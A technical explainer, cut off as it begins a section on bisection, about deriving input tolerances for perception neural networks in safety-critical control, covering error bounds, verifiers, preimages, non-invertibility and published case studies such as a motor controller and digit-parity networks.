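# Deriving input tolerances for a perception network that has no inverse

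## The task: from a safe system to a tolerated input error

A perception network is a neural network trained to turn a sensor reading, usually a camera image, into an estimate of a physical quantity, such as the distance to the car in front or the heading of an aircraft on a taxiway. A controller uses this estimate to choose an action, such as how hard to brake. Dirt on the lens, electronic noise, poor light or a deliberate attack can disturb the reading. The disturbance then affects the estimate and, through it, the action.

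Engineers usually start with what the system must never do and use control theory to work out how wrong the network's estimate may be before that can happen. They also need the input tolerance, which is how much the image may change before the estimate becomes that wrong. They cannot find it by running the network backwards, because many images give the same estimate, so they have to search for it.

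### The chain from sensor to controller

The symbol s denotes the true values of the quantities that matter, such as a car's distance and speed. The sensor produces a reading x, the network f computes an estimate f(x) of s, and the controller picks an action from f(x) alone. The action changes s, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats many times a second. The controller can't check f(x) against s, so it acts on a wrong estimate as if it were correct.

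Dean, Matni and colleagues simplify this loop in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) by treating the camera and the network together as one noisy sensor, whose output is the true value plus an error of limited size. The control problem then no longer involves the images, only the size of the error. Verification tools have made good progress where the controller receives a few numbers such as position and velocity, as *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes, but with a camera in the loop every component has to be open to analysis, including how a scene becomes an image. One current approach, used in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), is to train a second network as a stand-in for the camera, search for failures, and then compute sound bounds on the next states. The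 guarantee then covers the images that the stand-in can produce. A bound on the estimation error removes the need for a stand-in in the control analysis, but somebody still has to show that the network's error stays within the bound.

### Layers, perturbation balls and errors

A neural network usually consists of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a non-linear function to every entry of the result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(v, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built only from ReLU layers is piecewise linear. It behaves like a linear function on any region of inputs where no neuron switches between zero and positive output, and there can be an enormous number of these regions.

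Measuring the size of a disturbance requires a norm. Most work in this field uses the maximum norm, which takes the largest change in any single pixel. The perturbation ball of size δ around x is the set of all inputs x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than δ. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a δ of 2/255 lets each pixel independently increase or decrease by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

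The network is seldom exactly right, even on a clean image x. The nominal error is the difference between f(x) and s. The worst-case error E(δ) is the largest difference between f(x′) and s over all x′ in the ball, so E(0) is the nominal error and E never decreases as δ grows. If the rest of the system can tolerate an output error of at most η, the safe radius δ* of that input is the largest δ for which E(δ) ≤ η. Any δ up to δ* is a valid input tolerance for that one image.

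Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂)  
h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂)  
output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

At the input (0, 0) the output is 0. Suppose the true value is also 0, so the nominal error is 0, and let each input move by up to 0.1. The largest output is then 0.125, at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.05, so E(0.1) = 0.125.

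### Three kinds of checker

For a real network, nobody can read E(δ) off the formula. Programs check only whether, for a given input, δ and η, the output stays within the bound everywhere in the ball.

An attack looks for a single input that breaks the bound, usually by following the gradient of the output. Such an input proves that the bound fails, because anyone can run the network on it and check the result, but an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that the bound holds. In the small example, an attack that tried only the four corners of the ball would find an output of at most 0.10. If η were 0.12, it would miss the violation between two corners.

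A sound but incomplete verifier replaces the network with a relaxation, a simpler object whose possible outputs include all of the network's, and bounds those outputs. A common relaxation encloses each ReLU's bent line in a triangle. In the small example, this gives an upper limit of 0.144 on the output, while the true maximum is 0.125. This proves the property for an η of 0.15. The property is also true for an η of 0.13, but the verifier cannot prove it and has to return "unknown". The 2025 paper *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* uses 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run.

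A complete verifier always settles the question if it has enough time and memory. The leading method is branch and bound, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. The program first tries a relaxation on the whole problem, and if that fails, it picks one ReLU and splits the problem into the case where the neuron's input is negative and the case where it is not. In each case the ReLU is an ordinary linear function and needs no triangle, so the bounds tend to tighten. The program repeats this on whatever remains unproved. In the small example it would arrive at 0.125 and give the right answer for any η. The method is slow because the cases multiply. Incomplete methods scale better, although *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) warns that on larger models their bounds can become too loose to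 use.

Current tools combine the three. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the field's annual competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One deliberately plain entry, SuperSimple, runs an attack, then tries an incomplete proof, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the question. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adds branch and bound. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples the network at many points and can report that a property holds when the sampled outputs stay within bounds. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound", so they belong with the attacks rather than the proofs.

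### Splitting the task in two

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) formulated the whole task, from a safety requirement to a tolerated disturbance of the sensor reading, in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*. Research on attacks had mostly not studied effects beyond the network's output, and research on safe control had mostly taken the network's estimate as given. They defined a series of problems that span both areas. Problem 3 is to find a bound δ on the observation error that keeps the system safe over a finite period, which they propose to do in two stages.

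Problem 4 is to find, given only the controller, an η such that the system remains safe as long as the estimation error never exceeds η. Problem 5 is to find, given only the network and η, a δ such that no disturbance up to δ pushes the estimate further than η from the true value. Together, the two solutions ensure that a disturbance within δ keeps the error within η, which keeps the system safe. The paper describes Problem 5 as difficult because the network has no inverse function, and suggests bisection as a naive approach.

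With this split, a control engineer can solve Problem 4 without handling images, and whoever trains the network can work on Problem 5 without a model of the machine. But the same bound η then applies to errors in every direction and at every moment, although errors of equal size are not equally dangerous, as *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz et al., 2022) shows with a pendulum. Keeping the estimation error within η is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary.

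The bound η must also hold at every step of the period, and hence for every image the camera delivers in that time. A guarantee around the present image is not enough to ensure this. Wang and colleagues note that restricting the analysis to readings near the present one gives less pessimistic bounds, but that one must then also show that later readings stay in that neighbourhood.

An η can also come from sources other than control analysis. In *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019), the tolerance can come from a quality contract between a car maker and its supplier, or from the uncertainty of the labels. In a rough trial, two attempts to mark the lane centre on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image commonly differed by 10 pixels, so demanding more precision than that from the network would make little sense. Such an η is a legitimate engineering target,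 but it doesn't support a safety guarantee until someone has put it through the control analysis.

### Finding η: the motor study

Wang and colleagues illustrate the control half with a direct-current motor. Its state s consists of the shaft speed ω and the armature current i, and the control input u is the voltage:

dω/dt = −10ω + i  
di/dt = −0.02ω − 2i + 2u

An outside disturbance of up to 0.05 also acts on each equation. The motor counts as safe while both ω and i lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Every 20 milliseconds the controller computes a new voltage u = Kŝ, a fixed weighted sum of the estimated speed and current ŝ. The study compares four choices of the weights K.

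To decide whether a given η is safe, one computes the reachable set, meaning all the states in which the motor might be after k steps. The estimate equals the true state minus some error between −η and η, so the voltage equals Ks minus K times that error. Inserting this into the sampled equations of the motor gives a recursion from one set to the next:

S_{k+1} = (A + BK) S_k ⊕ (−BK)[−η, η] ⊕ GW

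Here A and B describe how state and voltage carry over from one sample to the next, [−η, η] is the box of possible errors in both quantities, W is the set of outside disturbances, and G maps these disturbances to their effect over one step. The sign ⊕ denotes the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one member from each set. The first term describes how the controller moves the possible states, and the other two enlarge the result to allow for the unknown errors and disturbances. The starting set S₀ contains every true state compatible with the first estimate. If every S_k stays inside the safe box, the motor is safe over the period.

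The first estimate in the study is (0.45, 0.45), close to a corner of the box. With η = 0.05, the true speed and current may each lie between 0.40 and 0.50. For controller 1, whose weights are −1.3150 and −2.5255, the speed after one step is roughly 0.818 times the old speed plus 0.017 times the old current. The new current is roughly 0.862 times the old current minus 0.052 times the old speed. The estimation error can add 0.151η to the current and almost nothing to the speed, and the outside disturbance adds about 0.001 to each. The upper limits of both quantities therefore fall from 0.50 to about 0.42 in one step.

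Wang and colleagues verified three of the four controllers at η = 0.05 over the next 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds. Controller 2 failed, although all four are asymptotically stable, so each brings the motor to rest in the long run if nothing disturbs it. They then varied η for controller 1 between 0.02 and 0.15, and could guarantee safety up to 0.05 but not from 0.1 upwards.

"Could not guarantee" formally means that some computed set reaches outside the box. The motor itself may never leave the box, because the computed set may contain states that no real run visits, and the actual estimation error may stay well below η. How loose the result is depends on the tool as well as on the machine. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares two methods on the same small rover with the same error bounds.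 The region of potentially unsafe states computed by the older method was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the region computed by the paper's own method.

Looseness does not explain the failures in the motor study, however. With controller 2 at η = 0.05, the true state can actually leave the box. If the estimate is (0.45, 0.45), the true state may be (0.5, 0.5), which is still just inside. The controller computes its voltage from the estimate, and its positive weight on speed makes it push the current up. After one step the true current is about 0.51, which is outside the box, even with no disturbance.

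Controller 1 at η = 0.1 fails for a simpler reason. The starting set reaches 0.55, which is outside the box, before the controller has acted. One step later the whole set is back inside, with upper limits of about 0.46 for the speed and 0.47 for the current. The limit of 0.05 is therefore the distance between the first estimate and the edge of the box, and no controller could raise it from that start. From a first estimate of (0, 0), the same recursion allows an error of 0.4 with controller 1. An η derived from a control requirement thus applies to a particular starting region, controller and period, and is of little use without them.

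Newer work derives η for more realistic machines. Lin and colleagues analysed an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, using a network that estimates its sideways position and heading from a wing-mounted camera. They measured the network's errors on simulated runway images, set bounds that contain a given share of those errors, and asked how large the share can become before the worst case takes the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. The limit was 0.9968. At 0.997 the original controller was unsafe, but others with different weights still passed, so retuning the controller can sometimes increase η without changing the network. The result guarantees safety while the errors stay inside the bounds, but about 0.3 per cent of the errors in the test set were outside them.

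In their second example, the error bound changes with time. A lunar rover navigates by camera, and in the dark its position error may grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights. The analysis gives the longest time the rover can safely leave them off. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) raises the related difficulty that the estimation error keeps changing as new measurements arrive. A safety margin that is wide enough now can therefore turn out too narrow a few steps later.

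### Bounding the network's error: the parity study

For the perception half, Wang and colleagues switched to a different example, training small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The 28-by-28-pixel images came from MNIST, a standard collection of such digits. An output near 0 means even and one near 1 means odd. Each network has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, followed by two fully connected layers. The three variants differ in the function applied at the end: none, a ReLU, or a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To imitate the continuous quantity that a controller would use, they took the value of the last layer before classification as the "state".

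For each of 100 test images, they then allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.01 and computed an interval that must contain the resulting change in the output. Their tool, LayR, is sound but incomplete. It starts with a crude interval for every neuron, then tightens the intervals of the important neurons layer by layer.

| Final function | Range of outputs | Average bound on the change | Largest bound on the change |
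|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 to 1.19 | −0.10 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.29 |
| ReLU | −2.12 to 1.23 | −0.19 to 0.19 | −0.47 to 0.51 |
| Sigmoid | −15.9 to 14.7 | −2.23 to 1.80 | −4.88 to 2.90 |

The sigmoid variant has much wider output intervals than the others, but its outputs also spread over a much wider range. As a share of each variant's output range, the average interval is 11 to 16 per cent in all three variants, and the largest is 42 per cent without a final function, 29 per cent with the ReLU and 25 per cent with the sigmoid. These intervals are large for a disturbance of one hundredth of the pixel scale. Wang and colleagues say the likely cause of the largest ones is the pessimism of their own bounds. The study includes no attack on the same images, which would have shown how much of each interval the network's outputs can actually reach.

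The intervals also describe a change in the output, whereas η is defined in terms of the output's distance from the truth. The two agree only if the network has no error on undisturbed input, as the paper assumes. For a real network, one has to subtract this nominal error from η, and only the remainder is available for disturbances.

The paper never joins the two studies. The motor has no camera, and no controller uses the parity of a digit. The paper attributes this separation to a lack of suitable examples and the limited efficiency of its method. It therefore states the problem of finding an end-to-end δ but does not find one for any system.

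### The forward question and the backward question

Three of the same authors, Wang, Huang and Zhu, did connect the halves a year later, in their 2022 paper. They simulated a car that follows another at a safe distance, with a five-layer network estimating the distance from small colour images. On the control side, they found that the car stays safe as long as the distance error is at most 0.14. The nominal error in their data never exceeded 0.0730. They then fixed the disturbance at δ = 2/255 and proved that it can shift the estimate by at most 0.0568. The total error is therefore at most 0.1298, so the system is safe at that level of disturbance, provided the nominal error is no worse on the road than in the data.

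This answers the forward question, which is to bound the error given δ. Verifiers are built for that question, and it suits someone who already knows how noisy the sensor is. A sensor specification needs an answer to the backward question, which is to find δ given η, because whoever writes the specification has not yet chosen the camera. An η of 0.14 in distance does not help them choose one, because a camera on a test bench has pixel noise and distortion but no distance error. A requirement on the camera has to be in units that its maker can measure, as δ is. A guessed δ that passes a forward check could still be used, but the check does not show how much larger δ could have been, so the buyer may pay for a better camera than the car needs. If the guess fails, the check does not show how far to lower it.

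For the simulated car, a single forward answer does not determine the largest tolerable δ. Of the 0.14 allowed, the nominal error uses 0.0730, which leaves 0.067 for disturbances. The proof at 2/255 needs 0.0568 of that, so part of the allowance is unused, and the paper does not calculate what larger δ would use it up. It does report the results of attacking the images in simulation. At 5/255 the distance error sometimes exceeded 0.14, though the car never entered an unsafe state, and at 10/255 about 17 per cent of the runs became unsafe. The largest disturbance that keeps this network's error within 0.14 therefore lies between 2/255 and 5/255.

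## Why the network cannot be run backwards

The network has no inverse function, as Wang and colleagues noted, so running it backwards from the largest bearable estimate, s + η, gives a set of images instead of a single one. An engineer who wants to derive the input tolerance δ, not guess it, must therefore measure how far this set is from the undisturbed image. The set always exists, but for a real network it is very large and irregular in shape, and describing it fully can take more computing time than anyone has.

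### Inverse, preimage and tolerance

An inverse function takes an output and returns the one input that produced it. It exists only if the original function is injective, meaning no two inputs share an output, and surjective, meaning every possible output comes from some input. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) starts from this strict definition and then adopts a looser one, which requires only that someone can in practice recover the inputs in a restricted set. A perception network does not meet even the looser definition, because a red car and a blue car 12 metres ahead should both give an estimate of 12 metres. The estimate therefore cannot determine the image, even among ordinary photographs.

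The preimage of a set of outputs Y is the set of all inputs that the network maps into Y. Mathematicians write it f⁻¹(Y), with the same symbol as for an inverse function, but it exists for every network and every Y. It may be empty, contain a single input or contain infinitely many. In the present task Y is the interval from s − η to s + η. Its preimage is the acceptable set A, which contains every image whose estimate is close enough to the true value:

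A = {x : |f(x) − s| ≤ η}

The safe radius δ* of an image x is the size of the largest perturbation ball around x that fits inside A. With the maximum norm, the ball is a square for two pixels and a cube for three. The safe radius depends only on the distance from x to the nearest unacceptable image. It exists whenever x belongs to A, that is, when the nominal error is at most η.

### A network with two pixels

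A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show what an acceptable set can look like:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The pixel values can be negative, and often are after engineers subtract the average brightness. The two diagonals divide the plane into four quarters, and f is linear within each quarter.

| Quarter | Signs of the two sums | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Right | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₂ |
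| Upper | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ < 0 | x₁ + x₂ |
| Lower | x₁ + x₂ < 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | x₂ − x₁ |
| Left | x₁ + x₂ < 0 and x₁ − x₂ < 0 | 0 |

The network outputs 0 at every point of the half-line x₂ = 0, x₁ ≥ 0, which runs through the middle of the right quarter. It also outputs 0 throughout the left quarter, including its edges, which is the cone x₁ ≤ −|x₂|. An inverse function would have to return just one of these points for the output 0, and the output contains no information for choosing among them.

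Now suppose that s = 0 and η = 0.6. In the right quarter, the acceptable inputs form an endless strip with x₂ between −0.3 and 0.3. Every input in the left quarter is acceptable. In the upper quarter x₁ + x₂ may be at most 0.6, and in the lower quarter x₁ − x₂ may be at most 0.6. The acceptable set is therefore an unbounded strip that widens toward the left. It is not convex, because (1, 0.3) and (−1, 1.6) both give 0.6, while the point halfway between them, (0, 0.95), gives 0.95.

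This set is unbounded, but the largest square around (1, 0) that fits inside it has a half-width of only 0.3, because the strip is too narrow for a larger one. The safe radius of (1, 0) is therefore 0.3, and bisection can find it without a drawing of the set.

Other inputs with the same output have different safe radii. Around (−1, 0), the square can grow to a half-width of 0.8, where its upper right corner, (−0.2, 0.8), gives exactly 0.6. Around (−10, 0), it can grow to 5.3. The output, s and the nominal error are 0 in all three cases. No procedure can compute the right tolerance from only the output and η, because the tolerance depends on where the input lies in the acceptable set.

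For the same reason, finding just any input that gives s + η is not enough. Both (1, 0.3) and (100, 0.3) give the output 0.6, but the second is about 99 away from (1, 0). An engineer who found only that point would learn that the tolerance is at most about 99, a bound too loose to be useful.

An acceptable set can also consist of separate pieces. The function f(t) = |t| is a small network too, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). With s = 1 and η = 0.5, the acceptable inputs are those from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5. At t = 1 the safe radius is 0.5, and the negative piece does not affect it. From t = 1, a change of −2 gives t = −1, where the output is exactly right, but a change of −1 gives t = 0, where the error is 1. A large disturbance can therefore be harmless when a smaller one in the same direction is not, so a tolerance has to cover every disturbance up to its size, and testing only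 the largest ones is not enough.

### Why many images give the same estimate

A 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a common size for vision networks, contains 150,528 numbers, while a distance estimate is a single number. Any network that makes this reduction gives the same output for many images, whatever its weights. Suppose two images have estimates of 10 and 20 metres, and one is gradually turned into the other along two routes, changing the top half first on one route and the bottom half first on the other. The output changes continuously, so it passes through 15 metres somewhere on each route, and because the routes meet only at their ends, this happens at two different images. There are infinitely many such routes, so infinitely many images give an estimate of 15 metres. A theorem of topology extends the result to every continuous function with fewer outputs than inputs.

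Digital rounding makes the number of possible images finite but still very large. With 256 brightness levels, there are 2⁶²⁷² possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size used in the parity study. A 32-bit output has at most 2³² values, so on average at least 2⁶²⁴⁰ images produce the same value.

*An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Nancy, Maillet and Barbier, 2022) shows how many inputs to a linear layer remain free once its output is fixed. If the layer has N inputs and M outputs, with M smaller than N, one can choose N − M of the inputs freely and solve for the rest. With 784 pixels and one output, for example, 783 pixels can take any value, and the last is then determined by the others and the output. The paper's method gives the whole preimage as a formula with free variables. It also handles piecewise linear networks, but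 the computation required grows exponentially.

A layer with as many outputs as inputs can still lose information, because ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The hidden layer of the two-pixel network computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which together determine both pixels. After the ReLU, the outputs determine both pixels only in the right quarter, where the sum and difference are both positive. In the upper quarter only the sum remains, and in the left quarter both outputs are zero.

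To be injective, a ReLU layer that takes n input values needs at least n neurons with positive output for every possible input, so it has to be wider than n, by an amount that depends on the weights. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, analyses the case of independent random weights and no added constants. For an input fixed in advance, about half the neurons are positive, but some inputs have far fewer, and the layer must be wide enough for those too. As the layer grows, the probability that it is injective tends to zero if the number of neurons per input value is below a threshold, and to one if it is above. Xie proves that this threshold is at least 4 and less than 7, and numerical calculations give a value near 6.698. For the 224-by-224 colour image, the first layer alone would need about a million neurons.

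If the weights are chosen deliberately, 2n outputs are enough to make a ReLU layer with n inputs injective. When a layer computes both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), subtracting the second from the first gives x. In the two-pixel network, adding two neurons that compute ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) would make the hidden layer injective, although the output layer would still reduce four numbers to one. Trained weights are not independent random draws and usually aren't arranged in such pairs, so Xie's threshold indicates roughly how many outputs are needed but can't establish whether a particular network's layer is injective.

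Many image networks also shrink the image on purpose. Max-pooling replaces each small patch, often two by two values, with its largest value, so the others can change without affecting the output as long as they stay below it. A stride of two applies a filter only at every other position, which also reduces the number of values. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) names both as non-invertible parts of common networks. Designers use them to keep training time reasonable and to make the output depend less on the exact position of an object. Once two images produce the same values at one layer, every later layer receives identical inputs for both, so a single lossy layer is enough to make their final outputs identical.

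An inverse function would also fail for outputs that no input produces. A network that ends in a ReLU never produces a negative number, so the preimage of −1 is empty. Nancy and colleagues point out that if a layer has more outputs than inputs, most combinations of output values are unreachable, and one can only look for the nearest reachable combination.

Some architectures avoid this problem. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) study blocks with as many outputs as inputs. They show that a block can produce every output if it normalises its input, applies a continuous function to the result and then adds the original input back. The normalisation keeps the function's contribution bounded, and the unbounded original input can make up any difference. They also prove that plain two-layer ReLU networks cannot reach every output for a non-negligible share of possible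 weights.

Unreachable outputs are not a problem when deriving a tolerance, because the search starts from an actual image. If that image's nominal error is at most η, the acceptable set contains at least that image. Unreachable outputs can also remove a constraint. If the network cannot output a negative distance and s − η is below zero, only overestimates can violate the bound.

### Networks built to be invertible

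Engineers can design a network that loses no information until near its output. The i-RevNet of Jacobsen and colleagues divides the values at each layer into two halves, a and b. Each block replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a + F(b)), where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. To undo the block, one reads off b, recomputes F(b) and subtracts it from the second half to recover a, so F needs no inverse. Instead of pooling, i-RevNet moves the values of each two-by-two patch into four separate channels, which halves the width and height of the image without discarding any values.

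They trained two versions on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One matched the 24.7 per cent error rate of ResNet, a standard network, but used 181 million parameters to ResNet's 26 million. The other, with 29 million parameters, kept the number of values at 150,528 up to the final stage and had an error rate of 26.7 per cent. Running the second version backwards from its last invertible layer reproduced the validation photographs with a relative error of about three parts in a million.

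The final stage of i-RevNet is still not invertible, because it averages over all image positions, applies a ReLU and reduces the result to 1,000 class scores. *PIE* (2021) also notes that networks of this type are invertible only up to the last layer and do not compress the data. An invertible distance estimator would have to output the distance together with 150,527 other numbers that hold everything else about the image. Running it backwards would require all of these numbers, but η limits only the distance, so the acceptable set would again contain one image for every combination of the other 150,527.

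Even when every output matters and a true inverse exists, the inverse does not give the tolerance directly. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = (10x₁, 0.1x₂), the input is (0, 0), and each output may be wrong by at most 1. Inverting the output (0, 1) gives the input (0, 10), which is 10 away from the original input. Inverting (1, 0) gives (0.1, 0), which is closer, so the tolerance is 0.1. Finding the tolerance this way would require inverting every output on the edge of the permitted range and taking the distance from the original input to the nearest result.

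The directions differ in a similar way in a real network. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly a small change to a photograph in each direction affected the last invertible layer. The 1,000 most influential directions accounted for 80 per cent of the total effect, measured as a sum of squares, and the first 10,000 for 97 per cent. The remaining 140,000 or so had almost no effect. A small change at that layer can therefore correspond to a tiny or an enormous change in the photograph, depending on its direction.

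### How far acceptable sets extend in real vision models

Experiments on large image classifiers give an idea of how large these sets are. A classifier gives each class a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence in one fixed class, like a distance estimate, is a single number computed from an image.

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) start from a photograph of, say, a goose and move towards a photograph of a terrier while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" nearly constant. At each step they take the difference between the current image and the terrier and remove its component along the gradient, the direction in which the confidence changes fastest. Moving along what remains leaves the confidence unchanged to a first approximation. They then add a small correction that raises the confidence, and they stop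 if the confidence falls too far below its starting value.

With one output and d input values, the gradient rules out only one direction at each image, which leaves d − 1 for the method to use. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region, so a straight path through n regions has to avoid only about n of the d directions, where d is typically 150,528.

They applied the method to about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each paired with five target photographs from other classes. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two networks, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. DeiT-S is a transformer, an architecture that relates all parts of an image to each other. The adversarially trained versions had also seen images that an attack had changed by up to 4/255 per pixel. The table gives averages, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Its last two columns compare the final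 image with the target photograph.

| Network | Confidence in the starting photograph | Confidence along the straight path to the final image | Root-mean-square difference from target | Largest pixel difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.008 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.029 | 0.746 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.011 | 0.116 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.046 | 0.821 |

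For the ordinary ResNet-50, the final image looks like the terrier, and on average no pixel differs from the terrier photograph by more than about 12 of the 255 brightness steps. The network still classifies this image, and every image on the straight line between it and the goose photograph, as a goose with high confidence. The set of images that the network confidently classifies as "goose" thus extends close to photographs of very different things.

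A straight line between two inputs in the same acceptable set can leave the set. A targeted attack can change a photograph slightly so that the network confidently assigns it to a chosen wrong class. Balasubramanian and colleagues drew lines from such images to genuine photographs of that class for 1,000 pairs, and the median confidence in the class dropped almost to zero between the two ends. Similarly, f(t) = |t| gives the same output at −1 and 1 but smaller outputs between them. A curved path inside the set may still connect the attacked image to the genuine one.

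A distance estimator might have narrower acceptable sets than these. A classifier's confidence flattens out near 1, so the network's internal scores can change a lot there while barely affecting it. An estimate in metres has no such plateau. The argument about free directions still applies to any network with one output.

Adversarial training makes the region of constant output larger still in one respect. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured average confidence inside triangles whose corners were a starting photograph and two of its final images. It was 0.56 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for the adversarially trained one.

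A larger region is not always better. Tramèr and others attacked a digit classifier that had a certified accuracy of 87 per cent for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. They altered images within that limit so that people read a different digit but the network's output stayed the same, and agreement between the network and people fell to 60 per cent. The definition of E(δ) holds the true value s fixed across the whole perturbation ball. If δ is so large that the disturbed image shows a different scene, a small E(δ) only proves that the network's output stays close to s even though the scene has changed.

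Other experiments start from noise. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded the values that a natural image produced at a chosen layer of a network. They then adjusted an image of random noise by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same values at that layer. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. They accepted a metamer only if the network assigned it to the same class as the original and if, on three separate measures, the two images' values at that layer matched far better than those of random pairs of images.

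Two experiments tested ten vision networks, with 22 and 21 participants sorting the images into 16 categories. Participants recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and for the latest layers recognition was close to chance. Many of these metamers looked like noise, although the networks classified them as reliably as the natural images. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise but never as easy as natural images. Matching a whole late layer is a much stricter condition than matching one final number, so the preimage of a single estimate contains all such metamers and many more images.

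*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, a 2025 follow-up by Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, generated images to match several networks at once by switching between the networks every few steps. At late layers, single networks again produced unrecognisable images. A group of four convolutional networks produced recognisable ones, but a group of four ordinary transformers did not. The result for convolutional networks suggests that one network merges many images that other networks keep distinct. An engineer who retrains or replaces a perception network should therefore expect a different set of acceptable inputs and derive the tolerance again.

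In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that were as far as possible from a reference image but still produced a similar response in one output of a network. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients and so also works on systems whose inner workings are hidden. When they maximised distance in pixel space, the images differed from the reference mainly in brightness and contrast.

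For 77 outputs of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the response fell by 34 per cent on average. That drop would exceed many output error bounds, so these images only approximate an acceptable set. Still, they point to a limit of any single δ. The perturbation ball treats all directions alike, so the most harmful direction determines its size. A network may well tolerate a uniform change in brightness much larger than its δ.

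Most of the images in these experiments will never come from a camera. A complete description of the acceptable set would have to include the noise-like metamers and the images of terriers classified as geese, but the safe radius depends only on the nearest unacceptable image.

### The difficulty of proving that nothing is lost

A perception network with fewer outputs than inputs always maps some different images to the same output, so no algorithm is needed to check. Whether a single layer wider than its input does this depends on its weights. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that deciding whether one ReLU layer is injective (never maps two different inputs to the same output) is coNP-complete, even if each neuron has at most two non-zero weights. If a layer is not injective, there is always a short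 proof of this that a computer can check quickly. But no method can settle every case in time that grows only polynomially with the layer's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

To show that a network has no inverse, it is enough to find one region where the positive neurons do not determine the input. In the two-pixel network, the left quarter is such a region, because both neurons are zero there. Showing that a network has an inverse requires an argument that covers every region, and m neurons can create up to 2ᵐ regions.

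Froese and colleagues also give an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as (d + 1)ᵈ for d inputs, and only modestly with the number of neurons. This factor is 9 for two pixels, but for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit it is a number with 2,270 digits. A follow-up, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), shows that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can confine this rapid growth to the number of inputs when a network has three or more layers.

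The 2024 paper's result on surjectivity bears more directly on tolerances. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, deciding surjectivity amounts to deciding whether any input gives a positive output, which is NP-complete. Proving an upper limit on the output is therefore coNP-hard over any set of inputs that contains a small open region, including every perturbation ball with a positive radius. This makes checking whether E(δ) ≤ η hard in the worst case even for a single δ, so replacing the inverse with forward checks does not remove the difficulty.

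These worst-case results do not imply that a particular ball around a particular image is hard to check. In a small ball, many neurons keep the same sign throughout, so a verifier can ignore most of the regions. In the square of half-width 0.3 around (1, 0), both hidden neurons of the two-pixel network stay positive, so the check needs only the formula for the right quarter, 2x₂.

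## Finding the tolerance by bisection

A forward check tests whether E(δ) is at most η for a given disturbance size δ. An engineer can find the safe radius δ*, the largest δ that passes, by repeating the check with a larger δ after each pass and a smaller one after each failure. This needs no inverse because the network only runs forwards, on images around x. Bisection keeps δ* between a value that passed and a value that failed, and tests the midpoint next.

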